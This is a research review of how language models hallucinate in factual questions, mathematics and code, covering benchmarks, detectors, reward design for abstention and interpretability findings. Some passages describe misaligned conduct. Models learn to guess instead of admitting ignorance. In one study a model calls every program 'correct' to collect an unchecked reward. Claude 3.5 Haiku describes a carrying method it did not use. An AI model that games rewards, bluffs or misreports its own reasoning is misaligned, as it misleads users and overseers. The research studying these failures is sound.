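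Coding needs a different judge because programs often define their own functions. A judge that searched the web for such a function would find nothing and wrongly call it invented. GPT-5-mini, with web search, therefore reads the whole answer and checks whether it tries to install a nonexistent package, imports something that doesn't exist, or uses an invented function or parameter. Any one of these errors marks the whole answer as hallucinated.

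The judge doesn't run the code or look for logic errors. ChatGPT's function that returned shared elements in the wrong order would pass, because every function it calls is real. HalluHard's coding rate therefore measures roughly what the package studies measured, but also covers functions and their parameters. Fan and colleagues compared their first judge with human annotators on research and legal questions, but report no such comparison for the coding judge.

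### Rates per claim and rates per answer

The table shows some of the results. The models date from the second half of 2025. For the first three domains, the judge checked five random claims from each answer in 100 conversations, or up to 1,500 claims per model and domain. For coding, it checked all 600 answers.

| Model | Legal, share of claims | Research, share of claims | Medical, share of claims | Coding, share of answers |
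|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 | 52.8% | 91.1% | 92.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

The last column can't be compared directly with the others. If each of n items in an answer is wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, the answer contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With search, Opus has almost the same rate for research (29.6%) and coding (29.0%). But if each research claim had an independent 29.6% chance of failing, 83% of research answers would have at least one failure among the five claims checked. Failures probably cluster in certain answers, so the real share is likely lower, but it could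 still be far above 29%.

The same formula works in the other direction. If a coding answer contains 20 package names and function calls, each with a 1.5% chance of being invented, about 26% of such answers would contain at least one invented item, close to Opus's rate without search. Fan and colleagues' headline figure of about 30% for Opus with search averages all four columns, so it mixes the two units.

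Comparisons within a column are safer. Rates fell in nearly every domain from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so the improvements in the newer and larger models helped with both prose and code. Reasoning before answering also lowered all four of GPT-5's rates, but DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated more on coding with reasoning (74.6%) than without it (67.8%). These results don't show that knowledge errors and reasoning errors fall together, because HalluHard excludes reasoning errors and compares knowledge errors in prose with those in code.

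The coding results resemble results on obscure facts. Of the 17 model configurations, 15 had their lowest hallucination rate in Python, by far the most widely used of the four languages. GPT-5 hallucinated in 28.7% of its Python answers, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala.

### What web search changed

Search cut Opus's hallucination rate on research questions from 84.0% to 29.6%, but its coding rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2-thinking, search cut the coding rate from 32.2% to 15.8% but did not improve its legal answers.

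The rise in Opus's coding rate may be chance. With 600 answers in each condition, a difference of 3.3 percentage points is only a little larger than its standard error of about 2.6 points. Most of the rise came from Elixir, where the rate went from 23.3% to 32.0% on 150 answers. It is unclear why search didn't help Opus when it helped GPT-5.2-thinking so much on the same questions. Both models used their default search settings, so Opus may have searched less often when writing code, but Fan and colleagues do not report how often it searched. Whatever the reason, the type of error does not by itself determine whether search helps.

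For research questions, Fan and colleagues report the judge's two checks separately.

| Model | Citation fails, no search | Citation fails, with search | Content fails, no search | Content fails, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented sources. Most of the remaining errors were claims attributed to real sources that did not support them. Part of the reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. Opus cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, so Opus may have done better partly because its sources were easier to read.

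HalluHard counts two different mistakes as hallucinations: misreporting a page the model has read, and inventing a paper. Only in the first case did the model have the information. Since the models couldn't read some sources, readers can't tell from HalluHard's rates how often each mistake happened.

Fan and colleagues see a parallel in code, where invented function calls outnumbered invented imports and installations. They suggest that paper titles and function names appear widely online, while the details of either are mostly found in the full source. The parallel is plausible, but programs usually contain many more function calls than imports, so a higher count doesn't show that each call is more likely to be invented. In the Delulu benchmark, by contrast, invented imports were the hardest type for most models to detect.

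### Errors over the course of a conversation

In the three domains that require citations, the hallucination rate rose from turn to turn. In coding it fell.

Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own mistakes, since each answer is based on the whole conversation so far. They counted how many of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared in later answers. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning mode to 20.5% for GPT-5.2, so direct repetition can explain only part of the rise. A model may also be more likely to invent a new source after it has already invented one, which this count would miss.

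HalluHard attributes the fall in coding errors to the way the conversations narrow. They start with a broad request to build something and move on to fixing one function or handling one unusual input, which leaves less room for invention. Legal conversations may narrow too, since the model playing the user was told to ask specific questions about precedents. But a narrower legal question often calls for a more obscure fact, while a narrower coding question can often be answered from the code already in the conversation. If so, the opposite trends come from the follow-up requests in each domain and are not evidence that one error leads to others in prose but not in code.

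### Obscure things and things that don't exist

Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions outside the main benchmark to test whether high error rates arise because models invent freely or because they have trouble with obscure material in particular. Some questions asked about real but little-known artworks and research papers, such as the dimensions of "Surface 6" by Abir Karmakar. Others used the same templates to ask about invented ones, such as which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian".

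Models abstained more often on invented items than on real but obscure ones, where they were more likely to give a false answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure item leaves a faint trace in the training text, enough to make a guess seem worthwhile, while an invented one leaves none. This agrees with Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

The result seems to conflict with the study by Dasu and colleagues, in which even the largest models went along with 61% of requests involving plausible but nonexistent software components. The two studies used different models and different tasks. A model can easily answer a short question about a painting with "I don't know", whereas a request for a program prompts it to write one. Fan and colleagues did not include code in this experiment, so it doesn't show whether models recognise invented packages as readily as invented paintings.

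### Three kinds of detector

Unlike HalluHard's judges, which need the web, the detectors tested in OpenHalDet use only the model and its answer. Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on answers from four open models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, to questions from 17 datasets. Factual questions came from TriviaQA and other sets, grade-school mathematics from GSM8K, and short Python exercises from HumanEval and MBPP. OpenHalDet counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, so reasoning errors are included this time.

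**Confidence.** The simplest method gives the model its own answer and asks for a number from 0 to 1 for how sure it is. The risk score is one minus that number. In a variant called self-evaluation, the model grades its answer as correct or incorrect, and the detector uses the probability the model gives to that verdict. A third method, perplexity, asks nothing. It uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens as it wrote them:

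perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of each token. If every token has a probability of 90%, the perplexity is 1.11; at 50%, it is 2. Higher perplexity suggests more uncertainty about the wording, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is true.

**Disagreement among samples.** These detectors have the model answer the same question several more times, five in OpenHalDet, with a temperature high enough for the answers to vary. SelfCheckGPT then uses a small language model to test whether the new answers contradict any sentence in the original. Semantic entropy instead sorts the new answers into groups with the same meaning and calculates

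entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of probability in each group. Suppose the five answers are equally likely. If they give five different birthdays, the entropy is 1.61. If four agree and one differs, it is 0.50, and if all five agree, it is 0.

This works well for a fact the model has to guess, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, but it fails for an error the model makes every time. A model that has misunderstood what "20% off" refers to would answer $96 in all five samples, and the entropy would be zero. Package names are a mixed case, since Spracklen and colleagues found that many invented names appeared in all ten reruns.

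The remaining detectors use the model's activations, and most are probes. Two of the strongest, SAPLMA and MIND, are small neural networks trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Li and colleagues trained them on 60% of the answers in a dataset and tested them on another 20%. Good scores on both TriviaQA and GSM8K therefore show that the same training method works on each dataset, but not that a probe trained on one works on the other.

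### Scores for facts, mathematics and code

The table gives AUROC for seven detectors, averaged over the four models. SelfCheckGPT appears in the version that looks for contradictions.

| Detector | Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Confidence | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Self-evaluation | Confidence | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Perplexity | Confidence | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
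| SelfCheckGPT | Disagreement | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MIND | Internal states | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

All seven detectors did best on TriviaQA. Most did noticeably worse on mathematics and worse again on code. Their ranking also changed between tasks. SelfCheckGPT was close to the best on facts but last on HumanEval, where self-evaluation came first. Li and colleagues conclude that no family of detectors is best everywhere and that access to a model's internal states doesn't guarantee a better result. On the smallest model, the three groups they compare had almost identical averages across all datasets, between 0.659 and 0.665.

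Some of the weakness on code may come from how the methods compare texts. Two correct programs can look completely different, and a model trained to spot contradictions between English sentences is poorly suited to comparing Python programs. Long mathematical solutions pose a similar problem because they can reach the same answer by different steps, which may be why semantic entropy was barely better than guessing on GSM8K. Comparing only the final answers, or the outputs of the programs, might work much better.

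The HumanEval scores are also very uncertain because the test set had only 33 programs. For the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity scored 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.77. MIND's score on TriviaQA, based on 1,964 answers, had an interval from 0.85 to 0.88.

The scoring method also makes weak detectors look better than they are. Li and colleagues decided after seeing the test results whether a detector's high scores should mean high or low risk. If a detector does worse than guessing, they reverse its scores, so no result can fall below 0.5. The published figures for Llama-3.2-3B imply that the 33 programs split into groups of 10 and 23. With so few programs, a detector that assigned scores at random would average about 0.59 after this step. SelfCheckGPT's 0.57 and MIND's 0.60 on HumanEval are therefore hardly evidence that either does better than guessing.

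### Labels from a model that did not run the code

The reliability of an AUROC depends on the accuracy of its labels. For every dataset, GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with one or more reference answers and labelled it correct, hallucinated or an abstention. Li and colleagues then dropped the abstentions. This method is reasonable for TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, and for GSM8K, where the final number determines whether the answer is correct. It is less suited to code, because a correct program may look nothing like the reference program and a wrong one may differ from it by a single character. HumanEval and MBPP both come with tests, but Li and colleagues do not describe running them.

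If the mislabelled answers are otherwise typical of their true kind, the effect on AUROC is easy to calculate:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − a − b)

Here a is the share of answers labelled wrong that are actually right, and b is the share labelled right that are actually wrong. If a is 10% and b is 20%, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.71. Incorrect labels could therefore make errors in code seem harder to detect than they are.

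Bad labels probably don't explain the whole gap. If they alone had lowered MIND's score from 0.88 on TriviaQA to 0.63 on MBPP, a and b would have to add up to about 66%, which would make the labels nearly useless. The trained detectors also had only about 100 HumanEval programs to learn from, compared with nearly 6,000 TriviaQA answers. But the score for perplexity, which needs no training, dropped too.

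Label errors can also raise a detector's score. If GPT-4o-mini tends to mark unusual-looking programs as wrong, a detector that responds to unusual code will match its labels, whether or not the programs work. Trained detectors are especially prone to this because they are trained and tested on labels from the same model. The code columns therefore show how well detectors predict GPT-4o-mini's labels. Comparing code with facts would require running the programs first.

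Model size may also matter. Li and colleagues tested the much larger Llama-3.3-70B on seven of the datasets. MIND scored 0.86 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on MBPP, a much smaller gap than for the four small models.

### CHORD: training on some tasks and testing on another

OpenHalDet retrains its probes for each dataset, so it can't show whether a detector built for one kind of error catches another. In October, *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing this. Four of its five authors had also worked on OpenHalDet.

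They mainly wanted a detector that works on models it wasn't trained on. Ordinary probes fail at this because each model arranges its activations differently. When Deng and colleagues trained four such detectors on two families of models and tested them on a third, the average AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. CHORD instead uses the relations between activations within a model. It takes activations from several layers and tokens, cuts them into blocks and links every block to every other in a graph. A neural network then learns which patterns of relations go with wrong answers. Training repeatedly treats one of the known models as new, which favours patterns that the models share.

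The table shows the results on unseen families, averaged over eight models. InterrogateLLM was the best of the detectors that need no training.

| Task | CHORD | InterrogateLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and conversational questions (four datasets) | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Code (MBPP) | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Tool use (xLAM) | 0.86 | 0.74 |

Code was again the hardest, but mathematics was slightly easier than facts, whereas in OpenHalDet it was harder. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, the same detector, perplexity, scored 0.91 in OpenHalDet and 0.65 in CHORD. Deng and colleagues count an abstention as a truthful answer, while Li and colleagues leave it out, but this difference may not be enough to explain the gap. The tasks' order of difficulty evidently depends a good deal on the set-up.

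In the experiment most relevant to whether errors have a common cause, Deng and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed the task. They trained each detector on six of the seven datasets and tested it on the seventh. CHORD averaged 0.78, while the ordinary trained detectors, which had been useless on unseen models, averaged between 0.64 and 0.68. Within one model, therefore, wrong answers to different tasks have something in common that a detector can learn.

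The average overstates this result, because four of the seven datasets are question-answering sets. A detector tested on TriviaQA had already trained on three similar ones. Mathematics, code and tool use are stricter tests, because the training data included no similar datasets. CHORD still did well on mathematics. It did worst on code, where its lead over the other detectors was also smaller. Deng and colleagues suggest that whether a program works depends on what happens when it runs, which may leave less of a trace in the model's activations.

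They also removed one type of relation at a time in the tests on unseen models. Removing relations between tokens lowered scores most on tool use, removing those between layers did so on mathematics, and removing those between blocks of activations did so on code. The overall scores after each removal were almost the same, from 0.759 to 0.763. The differences between tasks suggest that the signals of error vary somewhat from task to task, even if one detector can learn to use them all.

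## Training models to reason: effects on mathematics and on factual recall

CHORD found signals of error that are partly shared between tasks. Another way to look for a common cause is to change how a model is trained and see which errors become rarer. Developers have run something like this experiment since 2024 by training models to reason, mostly on mathematics and code. The models got much better at both, but some also stated more falsehoods about people.

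### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program sets the reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual setup for mathematics. The model writes out its reasoning and puts its final answer in a box, and the program gives 1 if the answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. For code, the program can run tests. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two projects from 2024, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3.

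Checking a numerical answer against a reference takes almost no time, and running a short program's tests takes seconds. Open factual writing takes much longer to grade. SAFE, for example, may run 100 web searches to check a biography with 20 claims. A short factual question with a reference answer is as easy to grade as a sum, but practice in algebra can help a model with new problems, whereas learning one person's birthday doesn't help it with another's.

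A popular version of the method, GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If the model answers a problem correctly twice, answers it wrongly four times and says "I don't know" twice, the average reward is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above the average, while the wrong answers and the abstentions are all 0.25 below it. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues found the same incentive to guess in benchmarks, but here it directly changes the model's weights.

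### o3, o4-mini and facts about people

In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card, a report on a model's safety tests, for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). Both were stronger than the earlier o1 in mathematics and code but had higher hallucination rates on PersonQA, which asks for publicly available facts about people.

| Model | PersonQA: correct | PersonQA: hallucinated | PersonQA: remainder | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: hallucinated |
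|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 20% | 79% |

OpenAI defines the hallucination rate only as how often the model hallucinated. The card describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then accuracy and the hallucination rate should add up to 100%, and on PersonQA they don't. The figures make more sense as shares of all questions, with the remainder left unanswered.

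On that reading, o1 attempted 63% of the PersonQA questions and o3 attempted 92%. This fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both accurate and inaccurate. Compared with o1, o3 answered another 12% of the questions correctly and another 17% incorrectly. If each right answer earns a point and there is no penalty for wrong ones, o3 scores higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, o1 scores 31 per 100 questions and o3 scores 26. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world, but said the difference between o1 and o3 needed more research.

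It is hard to learn more from these numbers. OpenAI did not publish the details of how it trained the two models, so something other than the reasoning training could have made o3 more willing to answer. PersonQA is also an internal test, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared nothing further about it. He doubted that the result deserved the dozens of headlines it received.

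### How later models changed the picture

OpenAI's later models improved on facts as well as mathematics, although the tests also changed. Two secondary accounts report figures from OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2. According to the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025), the average hallucination rate was 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Aigazine reports the share of responses with at least one major error, which was 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% for the same models. Aigazine's lower figures probably come from tests with web browsing, which reduced the rate according to the blog post. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 on the first measure and worse on the second, so the ranking of the models depends on the test set-up.

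OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the error the user had reported. It also did better than Sol on research mathematics. The gains on facts were largest at the lowest reasoning settings, which suggests that longer reasoning was not the main cause. The card gives no PersonQA score, so Astra can't be compared directly with o3 on that benchmark.

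OpenAI's announcement of Astra also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark", on which the rate fell from 12.2% for Sol to 4.2% for Astra. This appears to test whether the model makes false claims about its own abilities, because OpenAI describes a threefold improvement on such a test elsewhere in the announcement. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

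A model can apparently become better at reasoning without inventing more facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 70.2% of SimpleQA Verified correctly, the best score among the models compared. On a deliberately hard multilingual test, it was unsure and abstained on 55.2% of the questions and got only 12.1% wrong. In HalluHard, reasoning before answering lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate in all four domains.

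### The hallucination tax

A controlled experiment can show more than a comparison of released models. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models with verifiable rewards and measured how often they declined questions that have no answer. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 competition problems. The model o3-mini made unanswerable versions by removing key information, making it ambiguous, adding impossible conditions or taking out the question itself. One original problem asks, roughly, which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 if the average of the rest is 35 7/17.

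The answer to the original question is 7, from a list that runs from 1 to 69. The altered version leaves out that the list starts with 1. A model trained in the standard way made up an assumption to fill the gap, that there were 18 numbers, and reasoned correctly from it to the answer 37. Removing 37 from the numbers 27 to 44 gives the required average, but so does removing 7 from the numbers 1 to 69, and nothing in the altered question favours either answer.

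Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the questions in UMWP, a set of unanswerable word problems written by people, before standard training and 8% after it. Shi and colleagues call this drop the hallucination tax and report that refusal rates fell by more than 80% in some cases. Even before training, the models declined at most about 20% of the unanswerable questions on average.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for declining to answer them. The table compares standard training with training on this mixture.

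| Model | Declines unanswerable mathematics (UMWP) | Declines unanswerable factual questions (SelfAware) | Correct on GSM8K | Correct on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |

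The smallest model needed more unanswerable problems, but with a share of 30% it also learned to decline about 90% of the time. Accuracy on solvable problems fell a little, perhaps partly because some of the training examples were faulty. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's rewrites and found that about 13% had not become properly unanswerable.

The unanswerable training problems were all mathematical, yet the SelfAware column shows that the models also learned to decline factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But their only factual test consisted entirely of unanswerable questions, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The test should have included answerable questions too, as it did for mathematics. Declining a question that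 nobody can answer is also different from declining one whose answer the model happens not to know, such as a person's birthday.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises, some about events after a model's training and some that leave out essential information. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 milligrams of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the dog's weight. For three of the mathematics and science datasets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question.

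The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out the problem counts as abstaining. Llama 3.1 8B judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the non-reasoning models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and did worse even on mathematics and science, the subjects they had been trained on. Both reasoning models had learned from other models' written reasoning, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

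Tülu 3 provides a more direct test, because its developers released a copy of the model from each stage of training. The first two stages, which used example answers and then pairs of preferred and rejected answers, made the model abstain more often in most situations. Questions with missing details were the main exception. The last stage, which used verifiable rewards for mathematics and following instructions, made abstention worse.

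Longer reasoning did not reliably make models abstain more often either. With a limit of 4,096 tokens instead of 512, the reasoning model s1.1 solved more problems but abstained no more often on one set of unanswerable problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. While reasoning, the models often expressed doubt but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to decline it.

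A system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) that described when to abstain improved the results for both kinds of model. The prompt gave the models no new skills or facts about the world, so at least some of the failures occurred because the models were too ready to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they see as a lack of reasoning about uncertainty.

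### Paying for "I don't know"

If the reward causes the problem, developers could change it. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of r, "I don't know" gets b and a wrong answer gets nothing. A model that is right with probability p gets pr on average by answering, so answering has the higher expected reward when pr is greater than b.

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this rule during training. One of the models correctly answered 70% of the school mathematics problems it attempted. With r set to 1, the rule predicts that this model may stop attempting problems it could usually solve if "I don't know" earns more than about 0.7.

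They ran the same kind of test on code. A model had to judge whether a Python function was correct. It earned b for answering "correct", which the reward did not check, and r for reporting a bug with an input that triggered it. If b was too high, calling every program correct became the easy option. In all seven conditions, covering mathematics, code and logic puzzles, no run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model almost always taking the unchecked option. Setting r very high caused the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. The same payoffs can thus determine whether a model bluffs about code and whether it gives up on mathematics.

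Other experiments applied such rewards to factual questions. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41% of the questions and answered the remaining 48.7% correctly. At the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. The method did not work on open-ended questions, because the models almost never said "I don't know" to begin with. Training can only reinforce an answer that a model sometimes gives.

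*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the full reward of 1 for correct answers and for answers that express uncertainty. After this training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and on 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The model could have earned the maximum reward by always abstaining, but according to the paper, keeping the answers it was confident about was the easiest way to earn that reward without changing much.

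Penalising wrong answers can also stop a model from learning to answer. *KARL* (2026) examines a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that is right 30% of the time averages −0.4 by answering, so early in training it learns to abstain. Once it abstains in every attempt, all the attempts earn the same reward and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. The model may therefore keep abstaining even after it has become able to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) presents a theory of this collapse as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalise errors.

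The quality of the checker also matters. In *TruthRL* (2025), training with a poor checker produced very few hallucinations but also few useful answers. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) judge individual steps as well as the final answer, and penalise steps that lack support. They report fewer hallucinations with no loss of accuracy, and often a gain.

### PRISM: four types of error in one test

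None of these experiments measured knowledge errors and reasoning errors side by side on questions designed to separate them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to do this with 9,448 items of four types:

- missing knowledge, where the model never learned the fact (2,078 items);
- knowledge errors, where it learned something false or outdated (1,933);
- reasoning errors, where it has the facts but combines them wrongly (2,995);
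- instruction errors, such as exceeding a word limit (2,442).

The first two can both cause knowledge errors in the broader sense used so far. Wu and colleagues tested for missing knowledge using recent news, private information and invented entities, among other material. The reasoning items include mathematics and code, and the questions contain the information needed to answer them.

Among 24 models, those with lower rates of knowledge errors also tended to have lower rates of reasoning errors. This was the closest relationship between any two types of error, but there were exceptions. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of reasoning errors, at 17.2% compared with 24.7% for GPT-5.2, but its rate for missing knowledge was more than twice GPT-5.2's, at 12.8% compared with 5.6%.

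Wu and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and one trained on worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The table shows their error rates.

| Error type | Base model | Instruction training | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge errors | 43.2% | 38.6% | 67.0% |
| Missing knowledge | 12.0% | 11.8% | 29.6% |
| Instruction errors | 35.3% | 33.8% | 61.9% |
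| Reasoning errors in mathematics | 95.0% | 95.2% | 89.1% |

They conclude that remedies for one type of error often make another worse. The reasoning column supports this, but that training had the model copy written solutions and did not use rewards. It also made the model much worse at following instructions, which suggests that narrow training damaged the model generally. The drop in mathematics after instruction training was only 0.2 percentage points, too small to count as a trade-off.

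### Separate causes, or one tendency to guess?

A model gives a wrong answer only if it fails to find the right one and also answers instead of abstaining. Training can change how often either happens, so if it reduces reasoning errors and increases factual ones, that alone does not show that the two kinds of error have separate causes.

Most mathematics tests count only right answers, so they don't show whether a model has started to guess more. PersonQA's hallucination rate counts wrong answers, so it rises when a model guesses more. The contrast between o3's mathematics scores and its hallucination rate is therefore partly due to the different measures. When measured by accuracy, o3 also beat o1 on PersonQA.

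When researchers measured abstention in both mathematics and factual recall, it usually moved in the same direction. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, adding unanswerable mathematics problems to training made all four models decline more factual questions as well. This is good evidence that a tendency to answer carries over between subjects, but the experiment did not test answerable factual questions, so it is unclear how selectively the models declined.

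That tendency cannot explain why a model lacks the right answer. A model that doesn't know when Adam Kalai was born won't learn the date by training on algebra, even if it becomes more willing to abstain. Researchers could separate ability from willingness to answer by requiring an answer to every question, as Kalai and colleagues did when they told two models to make their best guess on SimpleQA. Running that test on facts and mathematics before and after reasoning training would show whether the training affects the two abilities differently. It would need a comparison model with the same amount of training on other material, because general damage like that in PRISM could otherwise look like a trade-off between reasoning and knowledge.

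## Signals inside the model: does a detector trained on facts catch errors in arithmetic and code?

In March 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its small models, handles short prompts, and found separate parts for having an answer and for controlling whether the model gives it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the work in plain language, and the details are in the company's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread.

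The researchers break a model's activations into features, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular person or numbers ending in 6. For a single prompt, they estimate how strongly each feature affects other features and the model's next word, and they call the resulting network a circuit. To check the circuit, they turn a feature up or down and see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts.

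### A recall circuit and an addition circuit

When Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of such a person. The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default for any question from a user. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people and answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers activated the "known answer" features in the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

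The same thing can happen without any intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, probably because Haiku recognised his name. When the researchers turned these features down far enough, Haiku declined to answer. Without any intervention, it also declined to name a paper by the less famous Josh Batson.

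A familiar name can therefore keep the model from refusing a question it can't answer correctly. This would also explain Fan and colleagues' finding that models give more false answers about real but obscure paintings than about paintings that don't exist. But the circuit is incomplete, since the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal strength, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Haiku refuse the question about Jordan.

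Addition works differently, using two paths at once. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, but the researchers did not see that method in its features.

Errors in such a circuit would probably be near misses. A poor estimate might give 85 or 105, and a wrong last digit might give 94. GPT-4.1 makes a similar-looking mistake. According to the LessWrong post *does 1025 modulo 57 equal 59*, the model gives a 53% probability to 59 as the remainder when 1,025 is divided by 57, and 46% to 58. The right answer is 56, which is also the largest possible remainder. The post does not trace the computation, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

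The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helps Haiku complete citations, so these two circuits do not divide neatly into one for facts and one for mathematics. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku adds 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for numbers that end in 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. A wrong publication year could therefore be an addition error rather than a failure of memory. Haiku also uses its addition features to compute the intermediate result 9 in a line of code, `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==`.

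Arithmetic and factual questions may also share a refusal mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a prompt that tells Haiku to act as a preschool student and asks for the square root of 27. Haiku says it doesn't know, and a feature for problems that "cannot easily be solved" contributes to this response. The feature is inactive for the square root of 25, but activating it there makes a refusal more likely. This is a preliminary result from one prompt. If it holds more widely, a hard calculation and an unfamiliar name could both contribute to whether the model declines to answer.

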